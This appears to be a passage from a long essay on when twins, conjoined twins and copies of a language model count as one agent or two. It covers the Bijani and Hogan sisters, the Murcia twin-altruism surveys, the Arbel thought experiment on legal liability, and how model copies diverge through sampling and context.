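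| | Ladan | Laleh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both study law | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Both study journalism | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| They can't agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each studies her own subject | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The last row would be possible only if the sisters were separated. While they are joined, each does better with either degree than with none, so they have good reason to agree on one. An agent who controlled both sisters and wanted only the largest total would not care which degree they chose, because both give a total of 4, but the choice determines which sister gets 3 and which gets 1.

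In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can cheat in secret. Neither Bijani could enrol in another faculty without her sister, but each could refuse to go along, which gave both some power. For small matters, they could alternate between Ladan's favourite and Laleh's, and each would average 2 points. Taking turns is much less practical with a degree that lasts several years.

By these figures Ladan had nothing to gain from separation, since she already had her 3 points. Yet Ladan told reporters that they could not stand another year or two of living joined. She may have given way on other things, such as where to live. She may also have wanted to make her own decisions, even when she would have decided the same. They also had medical reasons to separate, because raised pressure around their brains threatened their sight and Laleh had chronic headaches. So the risk they accepted is not a pure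 measure of how much they disliked compromising.

One woman can also be torn between law and journalism, and nobody would call her two people. But if she chooses law, she both makes the sacrifice and gets the benefit, and she can weigh one against the other without telling anyone. Laleh made a sacrifice that mainly benefited Ladan, and each had to tell the other what she wanted. If the Bijanis could have moved independently, each could have followed her own career, as they planned, while a woman torn between the two would still have to choose.

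Two people may therefore have to act together without wanting the same thing. Finding out whether they want the same thing requires asking what each would do if she could act alone.

The sisters did share the goal of having the operation. "That Ladan and Laleh live apart" is an agent-neutral goal, and each needed the other's consent to achieve it. List and Pettit, who allow that groups can be agents, might count the pair as a group agent, since the sisters made plans together and carried them out. But the plan they pursued longest was to be able to plan separately, and the group agent would still be made up of two agents, as a company is made up of its members.

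In 2003, Chou described the Bijanis as the only conjoined twins on record who had wanted surgery. Alice Dreger, who studies the history of conjoined twins, told Chou that conjoined twins usually regard their bodies as normal. But twins who don't want surgery can still have different aims and find the compromises bearable. Lori Schappell, an American who was joined at the head to her sibling, looked for a job of her own, and several employers turned her down when they discovered that she was conjoined.

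### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan were born in British Columbia in October 2006. Scans show a strip of tissue that seems to connect one twin's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory information in the brain, so doctors think what one twin's body senses can reach her sister's brain. Surgeons warned that separating them might be fatal, and the family decided against it.

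Dominus (2011), in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, describes five days with the family when the girls were four. The philosopher Tom Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, collected later observations, mostly from two Canadian documentaries. (The girls' neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, has the same surname.)

Each girl can report some of what is in front of her sister's eyes when her own are covered. Each can also tell where someone is touching her sister's body, and their mother thinks they find this easier than the visual task. At least one of them reacts to the taste of food in the other's mouth. When one is hurt, both cry, and their mother says she has never seen one happy when the other wasn't.

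Each twin can also control one of her sister's limbs. According to a 2014 documentary, a brain scan showed that each girl's brain processes signals from four limbs, three of her own and one of her sister's. Tatiana's brain handles signals from Krista's right arm, and Krista's brain handles signals from Tatiana's left leg. Each girl can move these four limbs at will, but also seems able to move the remaining limb of her own body, which would mean that both girls can control Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg.

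The Hogan sisters have different personalities. Their mother told Dominus that Tatiana was more lighthearted and that Krista more often hit or scratched in frustration. Only Krista is allergic to canned corn.

### How good the evidence is

Nobody has published a controlled study of the sisters, partly because their family protected them. Their step-grandfather told Dominus that doctors could do whatever the girls' health required but could not experiment on them. Kang (2022), in *Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, still found no controlled study when the girls were in their mid-teens. The evidence therefore comes from relatives, journalists, a few tests in clinics, and documentaries. Cochrane points out that documentary makers tend to pick the most entertaining moments.

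The best test took place when the girls were two. Their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's eyes. He recorded a strong response over the back of Krista's brain, where the visual areas are, and the test also worked with the girls' roles reversed. He did not publish the results. Some neuroscientists told Dominus that this method locates brain signals imprecisely, which matters more than usual when a second brain lies alongside.

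Their neurologist handed Tatiana a toy turkey that Krista could not see and asked Krista what it was. "Robin?" she said. Dominus also saw each girl sometimes name toys that only her sister could see, and sometimes fail. Nobody counted the successes and failures, so the girls' answers can't be compared with guessing. David Carmel, a neuroscientist, suggested that one girl might feel her sister's tiny movements and work out from them what her sister is looking at. That might explain Krista's answer, but it is harder to see how it could explain the response to the strobe.

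The details are also unreliable. Dominus reports that Krista likes ketchup and that Tatiana dislikes it so much that she tried to scrape it off her own tongue while only Krista was eating it. Cochrane, relying on a later documentary, reports that Tatiana enjoys ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it. Either someone mixed up the girls or their tastes changed.

The weakest evidence concerns shared thoughts. Their grandmother said that the twins share them, and Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) quotes another relative as saying that Tatiana will suddenly say "Stop that!" and smack her sister when nobody has spoken. She may just as well have felt a tug as noticed a thought. In a 2017 documentary, the twins, then about ten, said that they talk to each other in their heads.

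Cochrane suggests testing this by asking the girls to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud together. If they chose at random, they would match by luck once in a thousand tries. But, as in the tacit coordination experiments, both might settle on an obvious number such as 500 without communicating. An experimenter could instead give one girl a random number to pass on, although the other might see it through her sister's eyes without being told.

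So the sisters probably receive some of each other's sensations. No one knows whether anything like a thought or a decision also crosses the bridge.

### One experience or two

Philosophers have used the case to discuss personal identity, the privacy of experience and panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Most think the sisters are two people, but disagree about whether the sisters can share a single experience.

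Cochrane considers three possibilities. The first is that the girls have a single, unified consciousness, which he thinks is unlikely but hard to refute. One girl can sleep while the other is awake, they quarrel, and they talk about themselves as two. He thinks the best evidence against a single consciousness, though, is a difference in what each girl feels able to do. If only Krista feels that she can move her own legs, she has a sense of "I am doing this" that Tatiana lacks.

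If both girls feel a pain in Krista's arm, the other two possibilities are that they have two separate, matching pains or that one pain belongs to both. Two pains could arise because the signal branches and each brain produces its own, or because Krista's pain sets off a copy in Tatiana. Cochrane doubts that any feasible test could decide between one pain and two, because the girls would report the same things and behave the same way in either case.

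Cochrane therefore argues from how brains work in general. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything becomes conscious, so he reasons that each aspect of an experience is probably located wherever the brain processes it. The thalamus and earlier stages process part of a pain. Tatiana can receive the signal from Krista's arm only through those stages in Krista's brain, so Cochrane concludes that this part of the pain is one thing that both of them feel.

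Other theories of consciousness challenge this argument. Tim Bayne holds that the parts of an experience become conscious only together. Jesse Prinz holds that a perception becomes conscious only after the brain has integrated it and made it available to working memory. These wider processes are separate in the two girls, which suggests that there are two pains. Cochrane answers that a wider process may make the pain conscious without containing a second copy of it, and that copying it would be wasteful. He assumes that how a pain feels can be separated from the process by which someone comes to feel it, and readers who reject that assumption will still count two pains.

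Who is right matters little for the question of agency. On Cochrane's view, Krista may feel a stroke on her cheek together with control over her left arm, while Tatiana feels the same stroke together with control over her right arm. Neither girl has all three feelings, so their experiences overlap but are not identical.

Kang argues that even if two people shared an experience, knowing one's own mind would still differ from knowing someone else's. If Tatiana shared Krista's headache, she would know there was a headache without having to infer it from Krista's behaviour, but the feeling alone would not tell her whether Krista felt it too.

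Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, treat the merging of minds as a matter of degree. They list several things that would make a merger deeper, including how long it lasts, how much each mind relies on the other, and how little control each person keeps over what she does. The Hogans' connection has lasted all their lives, but each girl seems to have kept a good deal of control. Zohny and Savulescu compare them to an imaginary couple who pass some thoughts and feelings between their brains and remain two people. (They also discuss patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, a roughly opposite case.)

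### Whether shared experience brought shared intentions

The girls often moved as if they had one intention. Dominus watched them drag a bench to the bathroom sink together without a word. Their family described them suddenly getting up and walking to a cup, which Tatiana handed to Krista to drink from, though Dominus did not see this. A common intention would explain such scenes, but so would one girl feeling her sister start to move and going along with it. Their mother thought they had a private way of settling whose turn it was to decide where they went, which they would need only if they sometimes wanted different things.

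At dinner once, Krista bit into a piece of chicken, and Tatiana suddenly made a face and said it was yucky. Krista insisted it was yummy and tried to put it in her sister's mouth, while Tatiana cried and tried to hide. If Tatiana was tasting Krista's food, the connection between them caused the quarrel, because she couldn't ignore what her sister was eating as most children can. Soon both girls were in tears. Their emotions matched, as their mother says they always do, but they wanted opposite things.

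Another scene shows how twins can share a sensation and still have agent-relative goals. Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista could not see it, and Krista said, "Now do me." If Krista felt the tickle, she still wanted one of her own, perhaps for the attention. But she may have felt nothing and only noticed her sister's smile.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan rarely fought. When they did, each hurt herself by hurting her sister, and their hands flew to their own cheeks. Even if they were selfish, both had a reason to avoid fighting. They could still want different outcomes, because only one of them could wear the pink sweatshirt they both wanted. On a later morning, Krista let Tatiana have it and put on the grey one. "I am just me," she said, and Tatiana repeated it.

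Peter Freed, a psychiatrist, compared the sisters to two rival banks whose secretaries have started sharing memos without asking their bosses. Each boss then knows more about the other bank but still runs only her own. The comparison fits sensation better than movement, because the girls may also share control of an arm. For movement, a closer comparison is a driving-school car with two sets of pedals, in which the instructor and the pupil can both brake but each decides when to.

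Identical twins can share more than an origin and still not share a will. The Bijanis lived in the same situation day and night, yet formed different ambitions. The Hogans also share a situation, and the available evidence suggests that they share some information without putting it into words, but they have still disagreed about food and clothes.

The evidence about the Hogans' plans is weaker than the evidence about the Bijanis', who could explain theirs to reporters as adults. Most published accounts of Krista and Tatiana describe them between the ages of four and ten, and small children's quarrels over supper are weak evidence of what two women of 20 want from life. Synchronised speech or movement would not settle whether the twins are a single agent either, because, as Cochrane notes, one girl might be acting for both bodies while the other only has the experience of acting. Better evidence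 would be a case in which one girl changed her mind and the other's choice changed with it, before she had any chance to object. If they do talk to each other in their heads, they have a very private channel, but they would still need to use it to reach agreement.

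## Caring for a twin as for oneself: the Murcia studies and the example of Anna and Betty

When Krista Hogan let her sister have the pink sweatshirt, she put Tatiana's wish ahead of her own. Two sisters who always gave each other's wishes the same weight as their own would have nothing to fight over and would share one set of goals. Psychologists in Spain have asked how close real twins come to this, and two lawyers and a philosopher have asked how a court should treat a pair who shared all their goals in this way.

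### Feeling at one with a twin

Identity fusion is a felt oneness with another person or a group. Psychologists introduced the idea to explain why some people will fight and die for their country or their comrades, and later applied it to pairs. In *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism*, Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues (2017) measured it in middle-aged and older twins from a register in Murcia, Spain. The twins rated three statements, such as "I am one with my twin", from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). In a first sample of 190 people, identical twins averaged 7.97 and fraternal twins 7.01.

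Part of that gap comes from opposite-sex twins, who made up nearly half of the fraternal twins in the sample and averaged only 6.19. Same-sex fraternal twins averaged 7.76, almost as much as the identical twins. This pattern did not appear in two further samples, however. When Vázquez and colleagues pooled all three samples, the averages were 7.81 for identical twins, 6.86 for same-sex fraternal twins and 6.58 for opposite-sex twins.

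The pooled difference is real but modest. Many fraternal twins feel at one with each other, and some identical twins don't. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly picked identical twin would feel more fused than a randomly picked fraternal twin of the same sex about 62 per cent of the time.

### Forgiving a twin and dying for one

Vázquez and colleagues asked the 482 people in the second sample whether their twin had ever disappointed them by refusing a favour or failing to defend them against criticism, and about a quarter said yes. All of them then rated how willing they were to trust the twin again and to grant whatever favour the twin asked.

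| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Trust again, after a disappointment | 9.59 | 8.63 |
| Trust again, no disappointment | 9.73 | 9.47 |
| Grant a favour, after a disappointment | 9.37 | 8.79 |
| Grant a favour, no disappointment | 9.63 | 9.45 |

Identical and non-identical twins differed significantly only when their twin had let them down. Identical twins therefore seem more forgiving, though the evidence is clearer for trust than for favours. Almost everybody answered close to 10, which left little room for larger differences.

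The disappointments are also evidence that twins are separate agents. When a woman feels let down because her sister chose something she didn't want, she is responding to her sister as someone who makes her own choices, which a part of her own body does not do.

The third sample, of 226 people, compared their twin with other relatives. Asked whether they would do more for their twin than for their parents, identical twins averaged 6.00 and fraternal twins 5.01. When asked the same about their own children, they averaged 3.86 and 2.97, both on the "disagree" side of the scale. Identical twins were again more devoted to their twin, but on average they put their own children first. Since each twin has different children, their priorities could easily clash over an inheritance.

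Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, put harder questions to 1,443 twins aged 47 to 73 from the same register. Identical twins averaged 7.91 on the statement "I would sacrifice my life to save my twin's life", and same-sex fraternal twins averaged 7.44. The two groups did not differ reliably on three other statements that measured willingness to fight, for instance by hitting anyone who threatened the twin.

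In these same-sex pairs, women averaged 8.21 for self-sacrifice and men 7.14, a gap more than twice as wide as the one between identical and fraternal twins. Of all the groups, men with a twin sister were the most willing to fight. Tornero and colleagues suggest that belonging to the same family may be enough to make people defend a twin, especially where doing so fits a code of honour.

Tornero and colleagues could check whether identical twins only say what they think others expect of them, because some families are wrong about which kind of twins they have. The 152 identical twins whose families took them for fraternal averaged 7.86 for self-sacrifice, close to the 8.03 of those whose families had it right. So twins don't need the label "identical" to feel this way, although a mislabelled pair may still look alike enough for other people to treat them alike. The opposite check isn't useful,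 because only 28 fraternal twins believed they were identical, and an average from so few people could easily be off by a whole point.

The results fit kinship theory in direction but hardly in size. If one twin dies to save another of the same age, the cost and the benefit are about equal. By Hamilton's rule, identical twins should then be indifferent between the two lives, and fraternal twins, who are only half as closely related, should refuse outright. Yet the fraternal twins' average was only half a point lower. (Most of these twins were also past the age of having children, and a generous answer on the telephone costs nothing.)

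### Likeness and devotion

If likeness made people devoted to each other, someone who infers a single agent from likeness could argue that sufficiently similar twins would come to share their goals. Vázquez, Ordoñana and colleagues (2019), in *Why die for my sibling?*, tested something close to that premise with 248 Spaniards in sibling pairs. Each person rated how fused they felt with their sibling and how similar they were in character, using statements such as "My sibling and I are cut from the same cloth". They also rated whether they would die to save their sibling.

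Willingness to die correlated at 0.50 with fusion and at 0.23 with similarity. In a statistical model that already included age, sex and birth order, adding fusion raised the share of variation in willingness to die that was explained from 6 to 29 per cent. Adding similarity after that explained practically nothing more. For willingness to fight, fusion raised the share from 4 to 14 per cent, and similarity added about one more point, which could be chance.

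So a sister may feel very similar to her brother without being ready to give up much for him, or be ready to give up much for him without feeling similar. This result calls for some caution because the siblings judged their own similarity, and nobody measured it. Also, one of the three fusion statements was "I'll do for my sibling more than any other family members would do". That is already a promise of sacrifice, so part of the link between fusion and sacrifice is built into the questionnaire.

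Fused siblings also expected to suffer more if they lost each other, and this helped to explain statistically their willingness to die. People who would rather die than live without a brother have a reason that refers to themselves, so their reason is partly agent-relative in the sense used here. The theory of fusion does not treat such people as having merged, either. Vázquez and colleagues explain in the sibling study that strongly fused people keep a vivid sense of their personal self and put their own agency at the other's service, which describes one agent devoted to another.

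All these figures are stated intentions. For ethical reasons the questions had to be hypothetical, so no one in Murcia had to donate a kidney or give up any time. The researchers also measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so they can't be sure which causes which. The experiment on effort gives a reason for caution, because when young twins actually had to work for each other, identical twins did not work significantly harder than fraternal ones.

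### Too much devotion

Suppose the answers are sincere, though, and that Ruth and Ellen, the twins from the prisoner's dilemma, would each die for the other. It would be natural to think that they have one set of goals. They don't. Let x stand for how well Ruth's own life goes and y for how well Ellen's goes, and let k be the weight that each gives to her sister. Then they rank outcomes by

Ruth: x + k·y

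Ellen: y + k·x

The difference between the two is (1 − k)(x − y), which is zero for every x and y only if k = 1. Both sisters then want the largest total and agree about everything. At any other value they can disagree, because each puts herself first if k is below 1 and her sister first if k is above 1.

If a lifeboat had one free seat, two selfish sisters would fight for it, and two sisters with k above 1 would each insist that the other take it. The second quarrel is nobler, but the sisters still want incompatible things. Only sisters with k = 1 would not mind who got the seat, and they would still have to decide before the boat left.

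If a twin fully agrees that she would give her life for her sister's, her answer, taken literally, implies a k of at least 1. The Murcia questionnaires can't distinguish a k of exactly 1, which would give the twins common goals, from a larger k, which would not.

### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to work out what the law needs to know about agents. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. In the first version, Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. A court can punish Anna, send her to ethics classes or make her compensate the victims, and Betty will carry on as before.

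In the second version, each twin is equally happy whichever of them gets what she wants. Blaming Anna is then counterproductive, because she will gladly confess to everything Betty has done so that Betty stays free to pursue what they both want. She may also hand her property over to Betty before anyone can seize it. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must treat the twins as two agents in the first version and as one in the second, where it should punish both whenever either offends.

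The twins have the same genes, faces and upbringing in both versions, and only what they care about differs. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should count agents by the structure of their goals. They want this rule for AI systems, which have no bodies for a court to count, and prefer it to counting models or running copies of a model.

The second version is odd because being "happy if either succeeds" is different from caring for a twin as for oneself. Suppose each sister has 20 points, Betty can gain 10 more by cheating, and a fine takes away 15 (all invented figures). The table shows how much Betty values each outcome.

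| What Betty cares about | She stays honest | She cheats, court fines Anna | She cheats, court fines Betty | She cheats, court fines both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own points | 20 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| The sisters' total | 40 | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| The points of whichever sister has more | 20 | 30 | 20 | 15 |

A fine deters Betty if it leaves her with a lower figure than honesty does. In the first row, Betty is selfish, and only a fine on herself deters her. In the second row, where k = 1, any fine works, even one on the wrong sister. In the third row, the second version of the story, only a fine on both sisters works. Fining Betty alone cancels her gain but leaves the pair no worse off in anything they care about, so cheating is worth trying whenever she might get away with it.

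The sisters share a set of goals in both the second and third rows, so under Arbel and colleagues' rule the law should treat them as one agent in both. But the court still has to know what kind of goal they share before it can choose the penalty.

Real twins seem closer to the second row than to the third. In the first Murcia sample, Vázquez and colleagues also measured how much people wanted to share experiences with their twin, partly by asking whether they would prefer that both do equally well on tasks and tests. Identical twins averaged 7.49 on this scale and fraternal twins 6.73. Someone who wants her sister to do as well as she does won't be content when one of them succeeds and the other fails. For the same reason, punishing the wrong twin might deter a devoted pair more than it would deter strangers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

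### Two brothers in Cachoeira Alta

Arbel and colleagues cite the Brazilian paternity case to show that courts can fail to tell twins apart. Leal (2019) describes the case in *Multiparentalidade genética?*, an article in a Brazilian law journal. A girl, represented by her mother, sued a man whom a DNA test had already matched to her. He replied that he had never slept with the mother and asked the court to bring in his identical twin. The twin also tested positive, and he too refused to recognise the child.

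In March 2019 the judge, Filipe Luís Peruca, declared both men the father. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he wrote that since adolescence the brothers had used each other's names to attract women and hide their infidelities. He ordered both names put on the birth certificate and each man to pay 30 per cent of the minimum wage. Business Standard (2019) gives the minimum wage at the time as 998 reais a month, so each owed about 299 reais. Leal reports that the judge also ordered payment of half of the girl's medical, school and clothing costs.

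Accounts differ on what the mother knew. Business Standard reports that she could not say which brother she had been with. In Leal's account, the claim named one brother from the start and included a request for the court to declare both of them fathers only as a fallback.

The judgment does not depend on the brothers being one agent, since there were two defendants, two tests and two separate orders to pay. Leal objects that only one man's sperm fertilised the egg, so one of the two paternities must be wrong, and that each man is now both the girl's father and her uncle. If only one brother slept with the mother, one of the two denials was true, and the court made the brother who told the truth pay along with the one who lied.

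Leal compares the ruling to a rule about objects that fall or are thrown from a building. If nobody can tell who was responsible, everyone who might have been can be made to pay for the damage. She doubts that a rule about damages suits parenthood, though she accepts that the judge was protecting the child. Her comparison also shows that shared liability doesn't turn several people into a single agent, since no one thinks this happens to tenants when a court makes them all pay for a fallen object.

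The brothers' conduct also points to two agents. The Independent reports that each blamed the other. Tudo em Dia's *Gêmeos idênticos são condenados a pagarem pensão a menina* reports that one of them declared he had nothing to do with the case the day after the court publicised the ruling. Each wanted to avoid paying himself, which is an agent-relative goal. They may well have colluded, but wanting to keep his own money would give each brother enough reason to join the other in staying silent.

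The court lacked evidence. A test that distinguishes identical twins already existed, and the court mentioned it in its judgment, but the parties could not afford it and it might well have been inconclusive. Such a test is possible because most pairs of identical twins differ by a few early mutations.

An English court with the same gap in its evidence did nearly the opposite. Manx Radio's *Woman who had sex with identical twins told it is not possible* recounts that a woman had slept with identical twins within four days. One twin was on the birth certificate as the father, and the woman and the other twin went to court over it. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that neither man could currently prove he was the father. It also refused to declare that one of them was not, because "not proven" is different from "not true", according to Progress Educational Trust's *DNA test cannot prove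 which identical twin is child's father*. The judges thought science would probably be able to identify the father by the time the girl grows up.

Each girl has exactly one biological father, but the Brazilian girl has two legal fathers, and the English court could not establish either man as the father. How many fathers a court names depends on what it can prove and what it thinks the child needs.

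The table of fines helps to explain the temptation to make both twins pay. Only the penalty in the last column deters Betty whatever she cares about. A judge who knows neither which twin did it nor how the twins feel about each other can still deter them by penalising both. (Child support is not a punishment, but Peruca also wrote that the courts must repress such dishonesty.) However, an innocent twin may suffer. Dillbary (2021) also warns in *The Case Against Collective Liability* that holding a whole group liable can lead people who know the culprit to keep quiet or lie. And since a joint penalty works on selfish twins as well as on united ones, we can't infer from its success whether the twins are one agent or two.

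### One agent, or two who never conflict?

Now suppose that Anna and Betty rank every possible outcome in the same way. Arbel and colleagues would count them as one agent, because their deliberately practical definition covers any entity, or collection of entities, that acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals. The definition doesn't require consciousness or a single body.

A court can't see anyone's goals directly, and Arbel and colleagues admit that two AI systems may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. They propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. The systems in charge would lose money and computing power if they gave control to a system with different goals, so they would have reason to choose their partners carefully. Over time, companies whose systems had conflicting goals would tend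 to go broke. The law could then treat each surviving company as one agent without examining the systems inside it.

The obvious objection is that each twin still decides on the basis of what she knows. Suppose Anna and Betty want only for their restaurant to prosper. Each takes bookings on her own phone, and one Friday each promises the last table to a different party. Their goals did not conflict, but Anna made her promise without knowing about Betty's. They had common goals, which are one of the three marks of a single agent, but on that Friday they lacked the other two, common information and a common decision process.

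Arbel and colleagues themselves give this objection some support. They draw on John Locke's approach to telling thinkers apart, on which mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact with each other, and with no others, in the way that mental states typically do. Betty's memory of the booking will stop her from promising the table again, but it will not stop Anna until Betty tells her. By this test Anna and Betty are two thinkers, however well their wishes match.

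Arbel and colleagues can reply that the law has never required a responsible party to be a single thinker. It holds a company responsible for what its employees do, even when no one can identify the employee, partly so that the company will set up proper checks. If a court fined the restaurant for double booking, both sisters would want to avoid another fine and would probably start sharing information in a common list. The penalty would work because they have the same goals, even though they decide separately.

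That is a good answer for fines, but courts also warn and restrain people. An order that reaches only Anna won't change what Betty does until Betty hears of it. If the police lock Anna up, Betty can go ahead with whatever they both wanted. For these purposes, a court has to count the people who decide, and here there are two.

Matching goals are also too common to be enough to make a single agent. Two people on different continents might care about nothing except the survival of one forest, not mind who saves it, and never have heard of each other. If one of them set fire to a bulldozer, punishing the other as well would be unjust. It would also be pointless as a deterrent, because the arsonist doesn't know that there is anyone else to punish. Arbel and colleagues could exclude this pair by requiring a collection of entities to act together, but then the agent would depend on how its members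 coordinate as well as on what they want.

Anna and Betty's goals could also stop matching. Anna might fall in love or find religion and lose interest in the restaurant, and nothing about their arrangement would make Betty lose interest too. By contrast, when one person changes her mind, the change affects what both her hands do next. Arbel and colleagues ask for stable goals, and a court could count the agents again after a change. Still, if Anna's goals can change while Betty's stay the same, there were two sets of goals all along, which happened to have the same content. Anna and Betty were two agents who never conflicted, though a court could sensibly treat them as one when deciding whom to fine.

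## Copies of one language model: what they share and where they differ

Anna and Betty rank every outcome alike only because Arbel and colleagues imagined them that way. Copies of one language model are real, and anyone who argues that being alike makes two things a single agent can cite them instead if twins are not alike enough. To judge that defence, we need to know what two copies share and how easily different circumstances make them differ.

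### How a copy produces its reply

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an operator gives two copies of a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asks each for a second line that rhymes. Each copy turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, whose weights determine how the numbers change. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

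The copy also stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. In *Where is the Mind?*, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin call these links between tokens "attention streams". By their count, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses 64,000 of them to predict what follows token 101. In an experiment they describe, Claude, Anthropic's model, completed a rhyme with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line. A running copy can therefore hold something like a plan that doesn't yet appear in its text.

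Two copies of a language model have the same weights, so they share everything training put there, such as knowledge of history, a polite manner and a tendency to refuse certain requests. They also calculate practically the same probabilities when given the same text, but everything else about them can differ.

Two copies given the same text can still choose different words by chance. Suppose the weights give "rabbit" a probability of 0.7 and "habit" 0.3. The copies then pick the same word with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Operators can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, T, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, "rabbit" gets 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, and the probability that the copies agree rises to 0.74.

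At a temperature of 0, a copy always picks the most likely token, but its replies can still vary. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch can slightly affect the arithmetic. When the lab removed this effect, all 1,000 replies were identical.

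Two copies can soon produce different text even if they rarely differ on any one word. If two copies that have matched so far pick the same next word 99 per cent of the time, they have only a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of writing the same hundred words.

The copies usually start with different text. One copy's context may contain a contract and a lawyer's instructions, and another's a child's homework. Some copies can search the web or send emails, while others can only produce text. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the context, so if one copy looks up a share price, the figure is added to that copy's context but not to the others'.

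Many systems also let a copy store notes for later conversations. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) point out in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* that two such systems may show the same character while accumulating different memories. They also warn against dividing weights from memory too sharply, because further training can write information into the weights. If a developer trains only one of two copies this way, the two no longer have the same weights.

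### Weights and genomes

The copies' weights are the finished result of learning, unlike a genome, which specifies how a brain grows. If twin sisters both speak French, each had to learn it, whereas two copies of a model that can write French have that ability before their first conversation.

The closer counterpart of a genome is a model's design, training data and training procedure. If a developer trained two models with the same design, data and procedure but different random starting numbers, they would be rather like identical twins. Two copies of one model are more like a single adult who was duplicated this morning. Beckmann and Butlin compare such copies to an engineer in the television series *Pantheon*, whose captors scan his mind, run many instances of it at once and wipe their memories every day. All the instances have his skills and temperament, but none is aware of the others.

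| | Identical twins | Two copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | A genome, apart from a few early mutations | Weights, without any differences |
| What it specifies | How a brain grows | The finished result of learning |
| Knowledge | Each twin learns for herself | Both have everything from training |
| Chance | Affects growth throughout life | Affects the choice of each token |
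| New experience | Changes the brain | Changes the context but not the weights |
| Memory of that experience | Can last for decades | Ends with the conversation unless a system stores it |

The last two rows mean that differences between copies don't build up as they do between animals. In the simple model of development by Ehlman and colleagues, random nudges accumulate, so the variance after t steps is tσ². Differences between two copies may also grow during a conversation, but each new conversation starts from the same weights, resetting t to zero. After 1,000 conversations of 50 steps each, the variance would still be at most 50σ², whereas an animal without resets would have reached 50,000σ². If a copy reads stored notes from earlier conversations, it does not start afresh, and differences can build up across conversations.

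Copies can diverge much faster than twins. Jack Yufe and Oskar Stöhr developed opposed loyalties over separate childhoods, but an operator can give two copies opposed tasks from the start by telling one to argue for the prosecution and the other for the defence.

### Twins and copies on one scale

To compare copies with twins, we can write the answer that model i gives on run j as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢⱼ

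where μ is the average over all models, uᵢ is how far model i typically lies from that average, and εᵢⱼ is the variation from run to run. Two runs of one model have the same u but independent values of ε, so only u makes them alike. Their correlation is therefore

between-model variance / (between-model variance + run-to-run variance)

The repeatability of the clonal fish and the twin correlation are the same ratio, with fish or twin pairs in place of models. Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies it to a model that plays many assigned characters, or personas.

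Suppose the variance is 4 between models and 0.25 between runs (invented figures). The correlation between copies is then 4/4.25 = 0.94. If the copies do different jobs, and the differences in context add a variance of 2, the correlation falls to 4/6.25 = 0.64. By the formula used earlier for twins, the chance that two copies fall on the same side of the median drops from 89 to 72 per cent. For twins whose scores correlate at 0.5, the chance is 67 per cent.

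The figure for copies with different contexts is the fairer one to compare with the twins', because twins have led separate lives by the time a psychologist tests them. If both copies always had the same context, the context would make them more alike rather than less, and the correlation over all combinations of model and context would be 6/6.25 = 0.96.

The ratio also depends on how much models differ from one another. If the variance between models were 0.5 instead of 4, the first figure would fall from 0.94 to 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, even though two runs of one model would be as close as before. This is a concern because *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people and found that the models' values were more uniform than those of any human population.

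Even large differences between models may not be differences in values or personality. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examines answers to 60 questions about neuroticism, of which 33 describe an anxious person and 27 a calm one. Someone who agrees with the first kind should disagree with the second. People mostly did, so the differences between them mainly reflected the trait, while the differences between models mainly reflected a bias in how they used the answer scale. Two copies with the same bias would be alike because of that bias rather than because they valued the same things.

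One remedy is to compare the variation between runs with the variation between people, as *Answering the persona, not the person* does. If people's answers had a variance of 4, the copies' run-to-run variance of 0.25 would be 6 per cent of it. For twins whose scores correlate at 0.5, the variance within pairs would be 50 per cent. Including the variance from context would raise the copies' figure to 2.25/4, or 56 per cent, so copies at different jobs would differ slightly more than twins do.

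In measurements of writing style, how alike two runs of a model appear depends on what they are compared with. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) took three samples from each of many personas and computed intraclass correlations for seven features of their language. The average was 0.51 for the most consistent model, Qwen3-4B, and 0.17 for the least consistent, MiniMax-M2-Her. So even for the most consistent model, two runs with the same persona were only about as alike, relative to the range of personas, as identical twins are in personality. The figures would probably be higher if the comparison included other models with their own styles.

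### How steady a model's values are

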